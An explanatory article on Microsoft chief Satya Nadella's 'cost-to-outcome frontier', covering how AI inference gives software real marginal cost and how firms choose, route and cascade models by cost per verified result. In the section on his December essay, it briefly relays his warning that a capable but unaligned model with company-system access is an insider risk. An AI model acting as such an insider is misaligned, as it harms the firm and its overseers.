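# Nadella's "cost-to-outcome frontier" and the marginal cost of AI inference in software economics

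## Marginal cost, and why software was thought to have almost none

In his October 2026 annual letter, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella used the phrase "cost-to-outcome frontier" for the best available trade-off between what customers spend on running AI models and the results they get. For decades, a software company could supply one more customer, or one more hour of use, at almost no extra cost. But a product built on an AI model requires new computation every time someone uses it, and somebody has to pay for that. Nadella argues that this makes marginal cost central to the software business, where it had mostly been a minor concern.

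### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Marginal cost is the extra cost of producing or serving one more unit. A fixed cost stays the same however many units the company serves, and writing a program is the standard case. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units. If a program costs F to write and c to deliver to each customer, then with n customers

average cost = F/n + c

The first term shrinks as n grows. The second doesn't.

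Suppose a program costs $10 million to write and $1 per customer to deliver. The average cost per customer is $1,001 with 10,000 customers and $11 with 1 million, but the marginal cost is $1 in both cases. At a price of $100, the company loses about $9 million with 10,000 customers, breaks even at roughly 101,000, and makes $89 million with 1 million customers.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. Here it is ($100 − $1)/$100, or 99%. It is the same at both sizes, even the one where the company loses $9 million, because the cost of writing the program is not a direct cost of delivery. An investor can therefore infer from a high gross margin that extra customers are profitable, but not that the company has enough of them.

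### The standard account of information goods

The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian gave the usual account of this cost structure in their late-1990s book *Information Rules*. Information, by which they mean anything a computer can encode as a stream of bits, is "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce". Nearly all the cost goes into the first copy, and the producer cannot get that money back if the product fails. Each further copy costs roughly the same small amount, and there is no natural limit on how many the producer can make.

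A car maker whose factory is full has to build another one to make more cars. Varian noted in his 2001 survey, *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, that textbooks often assume a constant fixed cost and zero marginal cost, but that physical products rarely fit because almost every production process has a capacity limit. For information goods, he wrote, this assumption is "the baseline case".

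The same cost structure drives prices down when firms sell identical products. If two firms sell the same thing and a copy costs $1, either gains by undercutting the other at any price above $1, and neither recovers what it spent on the first copy. Fishburn, Odlyzko and Siders, in *Fixed fee versus unit pricing for information goods*, concluded that if marginal cost is zero and the firms don't collude, the price war ends at a price of zero. Something close to this happened to telephone directories on CD-ROM. According to *Pricing Information* (1998), a set of university lecture slides, the phone company Nynex charged $10,000 in 1986 for a disk of its New York directory, then two rivals put out their own directories using Chinese labour at $3.50 a day. Their disks started at about $200, and competition pushed the price down to marginal cost. According to the slides, a firm can last in such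 a market only by dominating it or by selling something different enough that buyers will not treat a rival's product as the same.

### What followed for software

If a copy costs $1 to make, knowing that cost hardly helps the seller decide whether to charge $20 or $500, so the seller looks at what the product is worth to the buyer. The lecture slides use Quicken, a personal finance program, as an example. Suppose 1 million people would pay $60 for it and another 2 million would pay $20. A single price of either $60 or $20 would bring in $60 million. Charging each group its own price would bring in $100 million, but the seller can't tell who belongs to which group.

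One way round this is versioning, in which the seller offers a better and a worse version and lets buyers choose between them. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) gives the example of Microsoft's Windows NT. The Workstation edition cost about $260 and accepted only ten simultaneous connections as a web server, while the Server edition cost $730 or more and accepted hundreds, although one outside analysis found the two to be essentially the same operating system. Sellers make the cheaper version worse so that customers who would pay more don't buy it. The worse version can even be free. Yahoo gave away stock prices with a twenty-minute delay and charged $9.95 a month for live ones. A seller can afford to give a product to a million people who pay nothing when each of them costs almost nothing to serve.

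Low marginal cost also favors bundling. In an example from Varian's survey, Mark would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and Noah the reverse. Selling the programs separately at $100 each brings in $400. Selling them together at $220 brings in $440, because both buyers value the pair at $220 even though they value each program differently. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Bundling Information Goods*, extended this to large bundles, where differences in taste average out further. They also proved that the result depends on low marginal cost. A bundle supplies every item to every buyer, including buyers who value an item at less than it costs to supply, so above some level of marginal cost, selling the items separately earns more.

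The same reasoning supports flat fees. If an extra hour in a word processor costs the seller nothing, the seller has no cost reason to meter it, and buyers tend to dislike meters anyway. Fishburn and colleagues described trials by the Bell telephone system in the 1970s that offered unlimited local calls for perhaps $7.50 a month, or 50 calls for $5.00 with a charge for each further call. Over half of the customers who made fewer than 50 calls usually chose the unlimited plan, even though it cost them more. They wanted protection from a surprise bill, overestimated their own use, and did not want to think about the price of each call. Software companies also had a reason to prefer flat fees, since metering discourages use and they want customers to grow used to their products. *Nonlinear Pricing of Information Goods* proves that, for such goods, adding a flat-fee option to a usage-based tariff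 always raises profit when metering costs anything to administer.

In business software, the flat fee became a charge per user, or "seat", that does not vary with use, so the seller only has to count users. A customer who works in the program all day pays the same as one who opens it once a week, and costs nearly the same to serve. Each new seat spreads the fixed cost over more users, which gives the largest firm the lowest average cost. But this does not guarantee a permanent lead, and Varian pointed out that WordStar and Lotus had each dominated a market and lost it.

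### Zero was always an approximation

Economists who wrote that marginal cost was zero knew they were rounding. Bakos and Brynjolfsson put the cost of storing a one-page news story indefinitely at about $0.0004, at 1996 disk prices. Once companies began to run software on their own servers and deliver it over the internet, they also had to pay for hosting, bandwidth, backups and support staff, all of which cost more as the number of customers rises. Fishburn and colleagues had already doubted whether flat-rate internet access could last, because providing it carried "substantial marginal costs".

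Seat pricing survived these costs because they were small relative to the fee and, for most office software, didn't vary enough between users to matter. Even if one customer uses fifty times as much server time as another, the vendor doesn't need to meter usage when the heavier user costs $2 a year to serve on a $100 fee.

### What happens when a model answers a request

Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer or carry out a task. Training the model is a fixed cost, like writing a program, but inference happens again with every use.

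Software first converts the user's request into tokens, the small pieces of text or data that models read and write. Providers usually bill by the token. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) describes the two phases of work that follow. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, called decode, it produces the rest one at a time, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 steps. Each decode step reads the model's parameters from memory, along with the "KV cache", a stored record of every earlier token in the exchange. Decode speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read memory and less on how fast it can do arithmetic.

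Providers save money by processing many users' requests together in a batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip loads the parameters once per step for the whole batch, so that part of the cost behaves a little like a fixed cost spread over more customers. But each request has its own cache, which the chip must read separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the cache for a 4,096-token prompt takes up 512 mebibytes of memory. Memory therefore limits how many requests one chip can serve at once, a kind of capacity limit that information goods were thought not to have.

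*Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses a price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which reads 3.3 terabytes a second, and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token for the model Mistral Large 2. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chip must read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token. Generating a million tokens then takes about three hours of reading, which costs roughly $6. With 1,000 tokens of context, the reading costs about six cents. Better design reduces these costs a lot, and DeepSeek-V3's cache is about a sixth of the size. Both models are now old, but any model that rereads its whole cache for each new token will have the same hundredfold gap between these two context lengths.

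Longer answers cost more for the plain reason that they take more steps. In addition, each new token joins the cache, so later steps have more to read than earlier ones. Adding up the steps gives a decode time for an answer of L tokens of

T = cL + dL²

where c covers the work that is the same at every step and d the growing cache. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, tested this on a small model and found that an answer of 1 million tokens took 1.8 times as long as a straight-line projection from 131,000 tokens. If the provider earns a price r for each output token and pays κ for each second of computing, the request makes money only up to a length of

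L = (r/κ − c)/d

and loses money beyond it. This formula is for a request with the hardware to itself; batching moves the limit further out but does not remove it. For ordinary chat none of this matters much. About 99% of the responses in the chat data that Feng and colleagues used were shorter than 5,000 tokens, and in that range twice the length means about twice the cost.

Reasoning models produce longer outputs because they write out intermediate steps before they reply. These tokens cost as much to generate as those in the visible reply. Feng and colleagues cite an average of 23,000 tokens per problem for one DeepSeek model on a 2025 mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers of at most three digits.

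Agents, which call a model repeatedly and use tools between calls, multiply the cost further. An agent normally sends the full history of its work back to the model at every round. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 rounds the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.5 million tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software problems and found that the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Most were input tokens. Providers reduce the cost by storing context they have already processed and charging much less to reuse it. Even so, in a closer look at one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading this stored context was the largest expense at every stage of the work. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may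 use fewer tokens, but they still have to reread their context.

Cutting tokens does not reliably reduce cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed 38% of the tokens that an agent's tools returned. The cost rose 6.8% because the agent spent extra rounds looking for what was missing.

The seller also has limited control over how many tokens any one task will use. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a much narrower spread of about 1.3 times between identical runs. But it also found that replacing a full task specification with a plain description raised token use by 30%, so customers who write vague instructions cost more to serve.

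### The flat fee with inference added

Together, these multipliers can make the cost of serving two people on the same plan differ by a factor of hundreds. When GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced usage-based billing for its coding assistant Copilot, it said that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had absorbed much of the difference (GitHub, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had announced weekly limits on its subscriptions. In its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic mentioned one user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". That figure is probably at list prices, so Anthropic's own cost would have been lower, but even a much lower cost could far exceed $200. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

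Now return to the program that cost $10 million to write. It has 1 million customers, who each pay a flat $100 a year, and it still costs $1 a year to deliver to each of them. The company adds an AI feature, and each call to the model costs 5 cents. A light user makes 200 calls a year, which cost $10. A heavy user runs agents and makes 10,000 calls, which cost $500. (Using one price per call flatters the heavy users, whose calls carry longer contexts.)

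| | No AI feature | 10% heavy users | 20% heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Ordinary delivery | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Inference, light users | – | $9m | $8m |
| Inference, heavy users | – | $50m | $100m |
| Gross profit | $99m | $40m | −$9m |
| Gross margin | 99% | 40% | −9% |

A customer becomes unprofitable after 1,980 calls a year, or between five and six a day. Each light user still contributes $89, but each heavy user loses the company $401, so it takes four or five light users to offset one heavy user. Once heavy users exceed about 18% of customers, the company has no gross profit left to pay for writing the program.

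The older pricing habits also work badly here. A free version for another million light users used to cost $1 million a year and now costs $11 million, more than the program cost to write. If the company raises the flat fee to cover its heavy users, light users leave for rivals that charge them less, and heavy users become a larger share of those who remain. Growth also makes the loss bigger. In the last column, ten times as many customers in the same proportions would turn a gross loss of $9 million into one of $90 million.

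## What Nadella argues

A software company that loses money on its heaviest users can charge them for what they use or serve them more cheaply. Microsoft is trying both, and Nadella explained why in a short passage of his October letter. The steps below follow Times of Oman's *Microsoft working to reduce AI costs, expand ecosystem as global adoption rises* (2026), and only the words in quotation marks are Nadella's.

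1. "Super Intelligence" is changing what every organization puts in and what it gets out.
2. Because these systems run on inference, marginal cost now matters a great deal in the economics of software.
3. Customers will therefore "increasingly measure the cost of tokens against the outcomes they produce".
4. Microsoft should work on giving them the best trade-off between the two, the "cost-to-outcome" frontier.

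The term "Super Intelligence" in the first step has been the US administration's name for all AI since September 2026, when an executive order told federal agencies to use it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. A year earlier, Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) had used "AI". Nadella's argument therefore covers ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, and it doesn't depend on machines that surpass people.

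The third step needs more support than Nadella gives it. A high marginal cost falls first on the vendor. Customers who pay a flat fee don't see the cost of a token and have no reason to compare it with anything. They start to measure token costs when the vendor passes them on, as Microsoft has begun to do. On its July earnings call, executives said that GitHub Copilot had moved to usage-based billing in June and that Cowork, an agent for office tasks, had added it in July (Microsoft, 2026). The third step is therefore partly a forecast about customers and partly a result of Microsoft's own pricing.

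Usage-based billing also lets a firm judge whether a program is worth its price for each task, instead of waiting until the contract comes up for renewal.

The fourth step raises a different puzzle, since a company that sells tokens would seem to lose when customers need fewer of them. Part of the answer is that Microsoft has more demand than computing capacity, so it can sell whatever computing it saves to someone else, though only while the shortage lasts. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from 28 October, chief financial officer Amy Hood credits efficiency gains with freeing capacity for customers.

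### From billing to the choice of model

Nadella reached this argument in stages. 卜 reports in *微软CEO深度访谈* that in June 2026 he told the technology newsletter Stratechery that agents call on a company's data around the clock and so drive up the marginal cost of computing. He concluded then that software companies would have to combine a fee per seat with a charge for use.

By 23 July he had drawn another conclusion from the same premise. ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’* quotes the post in which he asked how the benefits of the best models could spread when "software has real marginal cost for the first time". His answer was to "optimize the cost-to-outcome frontier", which meant choosing the right model for each task and improving everything around the model, including its harness (the software that supplies it with context, tools, memory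 and instructions).

"For the first time" is an exaggeration, because software companies already paid for hosting and support. The claim is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "real", meaning a cost the seller can't ignore when setting a price.

The July post also gave engineers a rule that a product's evals should keep improving even after Microsoft removes any given model from it, according to State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026). An eval is a repeatable test of how well a system does a task. If a team builds its spreadsheet assistant around the behavior of one OpenAI model, it loses much of its work when that model is removed. But if the team has a good test of whether the assistant's formulas are correct, and keeps its instructions and tools outside the model, it can switch to another model and carry on.

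Microsoft had launched its own family of models, called MAI, in June. It trained them partly in practice versions of Excel, Outlook and Copilot, rewarding them for completing the tasks that customers do there. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, stayed in the system, but Microsoft would send work to MAI wherever MAI did as well or better.

Six days later Nadella told investors about the same design. In its results release of 29 July, Microsoft (2026) quoted him as saying that the company was "advancing the frontier on the cost-to-outcome curve" so that customers could turn tokens into business results. On the call he said that keeping the harness, context and memory separate from any one family of models moved that frontier. He added that this separation also protected customers from interruptions "because every model is substitutable".

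### What the phrase refers to

By the end of July, then, Nadella was using "frontier" for something a customer looks for and also for something Microsoft pushes forward. The two are compatible if "frontier" has its usual meaning in economics, a set of options rather than a single best one. Suppose a firm can choose among four systems for answering support requests:

| System | Cost per request | Requests resolved |
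|---|---|---|
| A | 3 cents | 80% |
| B | 10 cents | 92% |
| C | 40 cents | 95% |
| D | 60 cents | 94% |

D is not on the frontier, because C resolves more requests for less money. A, B and C are on it, and the right choice among them depends on how much an unresolved request costs the firm. A customer using D can reach the frontier by switching to A, B or C. A supplier can move the frontier by offering something better than an existing option, such as a system that resolves 92% of requests for 5 cents.

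Mustafa Suleyman, whose team builds the MAI models, came close to this usage on the day of the July call, when he wrote in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that a firm has to decide where on the curve it wants to sit. But he also asked how to get the best customer outcome per dollar, which is a different measure. A ranks first on this measure, with about 27 resolved requests per dollar against 9 for B and 2 for C. It would still rank first if the firm lost a customer every time a request went unresolved.

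On the October call, Nadella used the phrase differently. He said that advancing the cost-to-outcome frontier "means delivering capabilities comparable to leading models" three to six months after those models come out, and "at a fraction of the training cost". Training is a fixed cost, whereas the letter's argument is about marginal cost.

Cheaper training lowers the average cost of a token but not its marginal cost. Suppose two models are the same size and cost the same to run, but one cost $1 billion to train and the other $100 million. If each processes 1,000 trillion tokens, training adds $1.00 per million tokens to the average cost of the first and 10 cents to that of the second. At ten times the volume, the gap shrinks from 90 cents to 9. Cheaper training leaves Microsoft with less money to recover, so it can afford to charge less, but the customer's options improve only if Microsoft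 lowers its prices.

Nadella said on the call that Microsoft would pass the savings on. But his first example was a security model with a lower cost per scan, which is a saving on running the model, not on training it. He seems to treat cheap training and cheap results as the same achievement.

The two definitions can even conflict. *Outcome per dollar becomes the frontier metric* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a late November post by Nadella about training runs of weeks or months that teach models to finish tasks in fewer tokens. O'Shei points out that this moves computing from the customer's use of the model to the platform's training of it. Microsoft thus accepts a higher fixed cost to get a lower marginal one. Such a run advances the frontier in the letter's sense of the phrase, but counts as a step back under the definition from the October call because training costs more.

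The letter, the July post and Nadella's later essay all use "cost-to-outcome frontier" to mean what a customer spends to get a result. The argument from marginal cost depends on that meaning, because nothing about marginal cost follows from how cheaply Microsoft can train a model nearly as good as another company's.

### Paying twice

In a 12 July post on what he called the "reverse information paradox", Nadella gave a second reason for firms not to rely on one model vendor, unrelated to token prices.

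PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* traces the original paradox to a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow on why markets invest too little in research. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it already has it and no longer needs to pay. This puts the seller at risk, whereas Nadella argues that with AI the risk falls on the buyer. Raj (2026), in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*, reports his claim that buyers of AI give up proprietary knowledge as well as money, because a model is of little use to a firm until the firm has given it information about how the business works.

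Each time an insurer corrects a model's decision on a claim, it reveals a little about how it judges claims. If the model's provider learns from those corrections, the insurer's rivals get some of the benefit when they use the next version. The provider might also build a competing product. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reported that several executives and investors besides Nadella had voiced similar worries about the AI labs within a few weeks.

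The comparison with Arrow is loose. In Arrow's case the loss is complete once the buyer has seen the information, whereas the insurer in Nadella's case loses something only if the provider keeps the corrections and trains on them. A contract can forbid that, but the insurer still has to decide whether to trust the provider to honor it, as firms do with any supplier that handles their data, including Microsoft.

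The paradox also doesn't fit neatly with the cost-to-outcome frontier, because the second payment, in knowledge, never appears on a bill. A provider that wants its customers' data could offer tokens below cost to get it, and a firm that looked only at token costs and results would choose that provider. Nadella reconciles the two ideas by having the firm tune its own model, which can be cheaper to run and keeps the knowledge in-house. This works if the tuned model is good enough; otherwise the firm has to decide what its knowledge is worth, and the frontier doesn't help with that.

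According to *微软CEO：微软也在混用廉价模型* (鲍, 2026), Nadella went further on 26 October, telling the podcast 20VC that within five years everyone would see a firm's private evals as its core asset. A firm with good evals of its own can test every vendor's model and pick the one that offers the best value.

### The December essay

Nadella (2026) made the argument most fully on 6 December in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, which separates the frontier of building intelligence from the frontier of building with it. The first concerns how capable models can become and how fast developers should go. Nadella welcomed both the debate about these questions and the White House accord on AI. Constantin (2026) notes in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* that Microsoft has not signed the accord. The rest of Nadella's essay is about the second frontier, which he identifies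 with the cost-to-outcome frontier.

Nadella's main idea is that a firm should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth", which he adapts from the economist George Stigler's work on how long to keep searching for information. More intelligence usually costs more, and at some point the extra result no longer justifies the extra cost. He also insists on results that somebody can check, and writes that any use of AI without a clear path to such a result "is a cost, not an asset".

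Some tasks hardly need a language model. Nadella describes "decision engines", small classifiers that pick from a fixed list of options in milliseconds. A bank might use one to sort incoming messages into complaints, payment queries and fraud reports. A large model would generate its answer token by token to reach the same label. Microsoft and its customers also use decision engines to decide whether to send a request to a large model.

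He makes a stronger claim about other tasks, that they "are getting saturated". Once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, a better model adds little. Processing a claim from a retailer doesn't get harder each time a lab releases a new model, so models eventually become good enough to do it. He thinks this has already happened for much everyday office work. His examples are a claims system at Unilever that now runs on cheaper models and GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which combines several models on coding tasks.

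He had said more bluntly on 20VC that the best models would keep a market at the very top, such as in scientific discovery, but that most everyday business use would go to open-weight or cheap closed models after a brutal price war. In the essay, he adds that extra capability can do harm as well as cost money, because a very capable but unaligned model with access to a company's systems is an insider risk, like an untrustworthy employee.

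The implications of saturation depend on how a firm measures it. A new model that raises accuracy from 98% to 99% seems to offer a small return, but it halves the number of errors. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a tool that drafts meeting notes, but a firm might gladly pay several times as much per task for it in a tool that approves payments.

Saturation also applies to a task in its current form, and Nadella expects tasks to change. Later in the essay he argues that many workflows took their present form because people had limited time and attention, and that firms should rethink them as intelligence gets cheaper. A model that is more than good enough to fill in an existing form may not be good enough to run the process that replaces the form. If firms take this advice, demand for the most capable models could grow even while the old tasks move to cheaper ones. He allows for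 something like this when he says that a new frontier model might give a firm a better point on its frontier, and that the firm might drop the model two days later after finding a smaller one that does the same job.

### The five-step method

Nadella arrives at a procedure that a firm can follow. The steps are his, but the retailer handling refund requests is an invented example.

1. Start with the outcome, using the most capable model available. The retailer wants customers to get correct refunds, so it begins from that and not from its present chain of forms and approvals. It runs a frontier model on real requests and finds out what the model lacks, perhaps access to delivery records. It keeps the traces, the step-by-step records of each run.
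2. Write evals that measure the business result. A test of whether the reply was polite and fluent won't do. The retailer needs to know whether the refund followed its policy, and whether the system gets the same kind of case right every time.
3. Find the right model for the job. The retailer tries smaller models on its evals and tunes one of them with its traces. For refunds under $10 it may turn out that ordinary software is enough.
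4. Route by difficulty. A decision engine sends routine requests to the small model, and a dispute over a $3,000 television that arrived broken to the frontier model.
5. Keep going. Each run produces new evidence about what went wrong, and the retailer uses it to improve the tools, models and evals, then checks whether the next run gives a better result or the same result for less.

The order starts with an expensive model. A firm that begins with a cheap model and gets poor results can't tell whether the model is too weak, the instructions are bad or some information is missing. If it begins with the best model available, it can mostly rule out the first explanation and fix the other problems before it looks for savings.

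Most of this work is a fixed cost. If writing the evals and tuning a small model takes $200,000 of staff time and saves 20 cents a request, the retailer breaks even after a million requests. A firm with 5,000 requests a year would do better to send them all to a frontier model. So the method suits large firms and tasks that they repeat very often, and it restores some of the economies of scale that software lost to inference costs. It also requires results that the firm can check, and an eval is much easier to write for a refund than for a marketing strategy.

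### What Microsoft stands to gain

Microsoft sells something for nearly every step of this method. Its Foundry platform offers thousands of models from different makers and tools for building and testing agents. It also sells the small MAI models and its own decision engine. For firms that can't do the work themselves, it launched Microsoft Frontier Co. in July to place 6,000 engineers and industry specialists with customers. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, called Nadella's case strong but convenient for the company that offers Copilot. 鲍 makes a similar point about the October interview, noting that Microsoft makes, coordinates and governs models and has products to sell in each role.

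The paradox essay drew the same criticism. Singh (2026), in *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, accepts the analysis but observes that Nadella has more to lose than any other chief executive if firms keep their knowledge outside his cloud. ITPro found the warning about AI labs peculiar coming from a company whose core products run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Microsoft's financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Inference costs money, and a firm that pays for more capability than it needs is wasting money, whether or not Microsoft profits from saying so. But that interest is a reason to check the claims based on Microsoft's own reports, especially the claim that cheaper systems do the job as well.

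On the July call, Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked how Microsoft would benefit from a move to open and custom models when it also had so much business with the frontier labs. Nadella talked mostly about customers, saying that a firm should keep its harness, memory and context outside the model so that it can swap any model for another and stay in control. Hood said that demand for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, was growing "no matter what model is chosen", and that the same infrastructure could serve all of them.

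Microsoft owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has something to gain when frontier models sell well. But it earns cloud revenue whichever model a customer picks. According to Silicon Canals, being able to swap models also lowers Microsoft's own costs and gives it more leverage while it expands its in-house models and chips. Nadella wants model makers to compete on price, much as sellers of CD-ROM telephone directories did. He said in October that a developer should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete for every task rather than once a quarter. If they do, the profit will tend to go to whoever sells the part of the system that customers can't easily replace.

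State of AI argues that if a firm keeps its harness, memory, training environments and security controls all in Foundry and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, it has replaced dependence on a model vendor with dependence on a platform vendor. State of AI suggests applying Nadella's own rule to Microsoft by asking whether the firm's system would keep improving if the firm removed Microsoft's layer.

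Being able to replace any model reassures a customer who worries that OpenAI will raise its prices or that one model will refuse a task. It doesn't answer the objection, which is about the rest of a firm's work in Foundry. Making it easier to change models inside Foundry gives the firm more reason to keep that work there.

Some of Microsoft's practices make it easier for customers to leave. It encourages firms to tune models whose weights they own, and it lets other cloud services, such as Fireworks AI and Baseten, offer its MAI models. A firm could take a tuned open-weight model elsewhere, along with its evals and traces if it has kept them in a form that other software can read. The harness would be harder to replace. On the October call, Nadella announced that customers could now build on the harness behind Copilot, and described this as "a Microsoft-managed way to build agents" that preserves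 their choice of model. A customer who left would have to rebuild whatever Microsoft had been managing, and a comparison of tokens with outcomes omits that cost.

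## How to calculate the cost of an outcome

Nadella gives no formula for the cost of an outcome, but most of his argument fits a short one. Let c be the inference cost of one attempt at a task, v the cost of checking the result, and p the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and the firm keeps trying until one passes the check, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost per verified success = (c + v)/p

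At a success rate of 50%, the firm needs two attempts on average and pays to run and check both.

The inference cost c has to be an average over all attempts, including failed ones, which often cost more because a stuck agent keeps trying things. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones. The gap was far larger in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't, and the total cost of all its runs came to $838 per solved task. Counting only the successful runs would underestimate the cost of a solved task by a factor of eight.

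The checking cost v is often the cost of a person's time. An accountant who earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes checking each result adds $5 per result. Software can check some results for almost nothing, such as by running a test suite, but a model that checks another model's work uses tokens too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that checking every step of a coding agent's work made the total cost 2.1 to 3.9 times that of the unchecked agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the gap between computing and checking costs is growing, because computing gets cheaper while the experts who can judge difficult work remain scarce. It predicts that this will push firms to skip the check.

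The success rate p depends on the model, its harness, the mix of tasks and what the firm counts as a success, which can be hard to define.

### A small model against a frontier model

The models and prices in this example are invented. A small model costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. A frontier model costs $0.60 and succeeds 97% of the time.

| | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
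| Inference cost per attempt | $0.05 | $0.60 |
| Success rate | 80% | 97% |
| Cost per success, $1 check | $1.31 | $1.65 |
| Cost per success, $5 check | $6.31 | $5.77 |

The frontier model's tokens cost twelve times as much as the small model's, but it costs less per success when a check costs $5. For each success, the small model saves about 56 cents of inference but requires about 0.22 more checks, so the frontier model is cheaper when a check costs more than about $2.54.

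This break-even point is proportional to the price of inference, so if both models became 90% cheaper, it would fall to about 25 cents. A general fall in token prices therefore strengthens the case for the more capable model wherever people still check the work.

### Errors that get past the check

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose it lets through a share m of the wrong results, and each of these costs the firm L in refunds, repairs or lost customers. Then

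expected cost per correct result = (c + v + (1 − p)mL)/p

If the $1 check misses one wrong result in ten and each miss costs $20, the small model's cost rises from $1.31 to $1.81, while the frontier model's rises only from $1.65 to $1.71. The frontier model is then cheaper again, even though the price of a check hasn't changed. With this check, the frontier model is cheaper whenever a missed error costs more than about $15.

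L is hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call the cost of a mistake the "price of error" and estimate it for a medical diagnosis. They multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. This leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the full cost is probably much higher.

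They conclude from such figures that a firm automating meaningful work should usually pick the most powerful model available, because mistakes cost so much more than inference. This is in tension with Nadella's advice to match the model to the task. Their argument is strongest for single questions, which cost ten cents or less even with the best models they tested, and weaker for long agent tasks, where one attempt can cost hundreds of dollars.

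A check can also reject correct results. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested an automatic checker on simulated customer service for a retailer. It cost less than a cent per task and rejected 83 of 137 wrong results, but also 16 of 92 correct ones. Ignoring its cost, the checker is worth using if a wrong result does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Rejecting a result also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has issued a refund to the wrong customer, the firm can't fix that just by running the task again.

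### Why retries disappoint

A firm that runs the small model once on each of 100 different tasks, at $1 per check, spends $105 and gets 80 correct results. This comes to $1.31 per correct result, whether or not the attempts are independent, and leaves 20 tasks undone. The formula also gives $1.31 as the expected cost of finishing any particular task, but this is true only if a second attempt at a failed task is as likely to succeed as the first was.

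Repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't independent. A model that fails because it misreads the refund policy will probably misread it again. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts but failed 106 tasks all 20 times. If its attempts had been independent, with the same odds on every task, the chance of it failing a given task 20 times in a row would have been about one in three billion.

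Assuming that retries are independent favors the small model, because it needs them more often. In the extreme case, retries never help and an employee has to finish whatever the model can't, at $10 a task. With a $1 check, the small model then costs $1.05 + 0.20 × $10 = $3.05 per task, and the frontier model costs $1.60 + 0.03 × $10 = $1.90.

Real models fall between the two extremes, and a model that succeeds less often does not always have more tasks that it fails on every attempt. In the same study, Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in only 57.4% of its attempts, but it failed every attempt on just 31 tasks. With a reliable way to check results, a firm would gain more from retrying Kimi-K3 than from retrying Opus 5.

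Repeated errors are also harder to catch. *VeriHarness* (2026) found that its automatic checker sometimes upheld claims that were wrong in all ten of a model's attempts at a task. A checker that compares attempts has little evidence of an error when they all agree.

### Sending only the failures to the frontier model

The firm in the invented example can also use both models. It can run the small model first, check the result, and send only the failures to the frontier model, once each. Engineers call this a cascade.

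Out of every 100 tasks, the small model fails on 20 and the frontier model fails on three. In the worst case, all three are among the small model's 20 failures, and the frontier model solves the other 17, or 85%. This calculation assumes the worst case, which brings the total solved to 97. The 85% is lower than the frontier model's usual 97% because the leftover tasks are harder than average. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger and Liu, 2025) notes that the errors of small and large models are correlated.

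The cost per task is

cascade: ($0.05 + v) + 0.20 × ($0.60 + v) = $0.17 + 1.2v

frontier model alone: $0.60 + v

At $1 per check, the cascade costs $1.37 and the frontier model costs $1.60, both with a 97% success rate. The cascade's inference costs 43 cents less, but it needs 0.2 more checks per task, so it is cheaper only when a check costs less than $2.15.

In general, with subscript 1 for the small model and 2 for the frontier model, the cascade is cheaper when

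c₁ + (1 − p₁)v < p₁c₂

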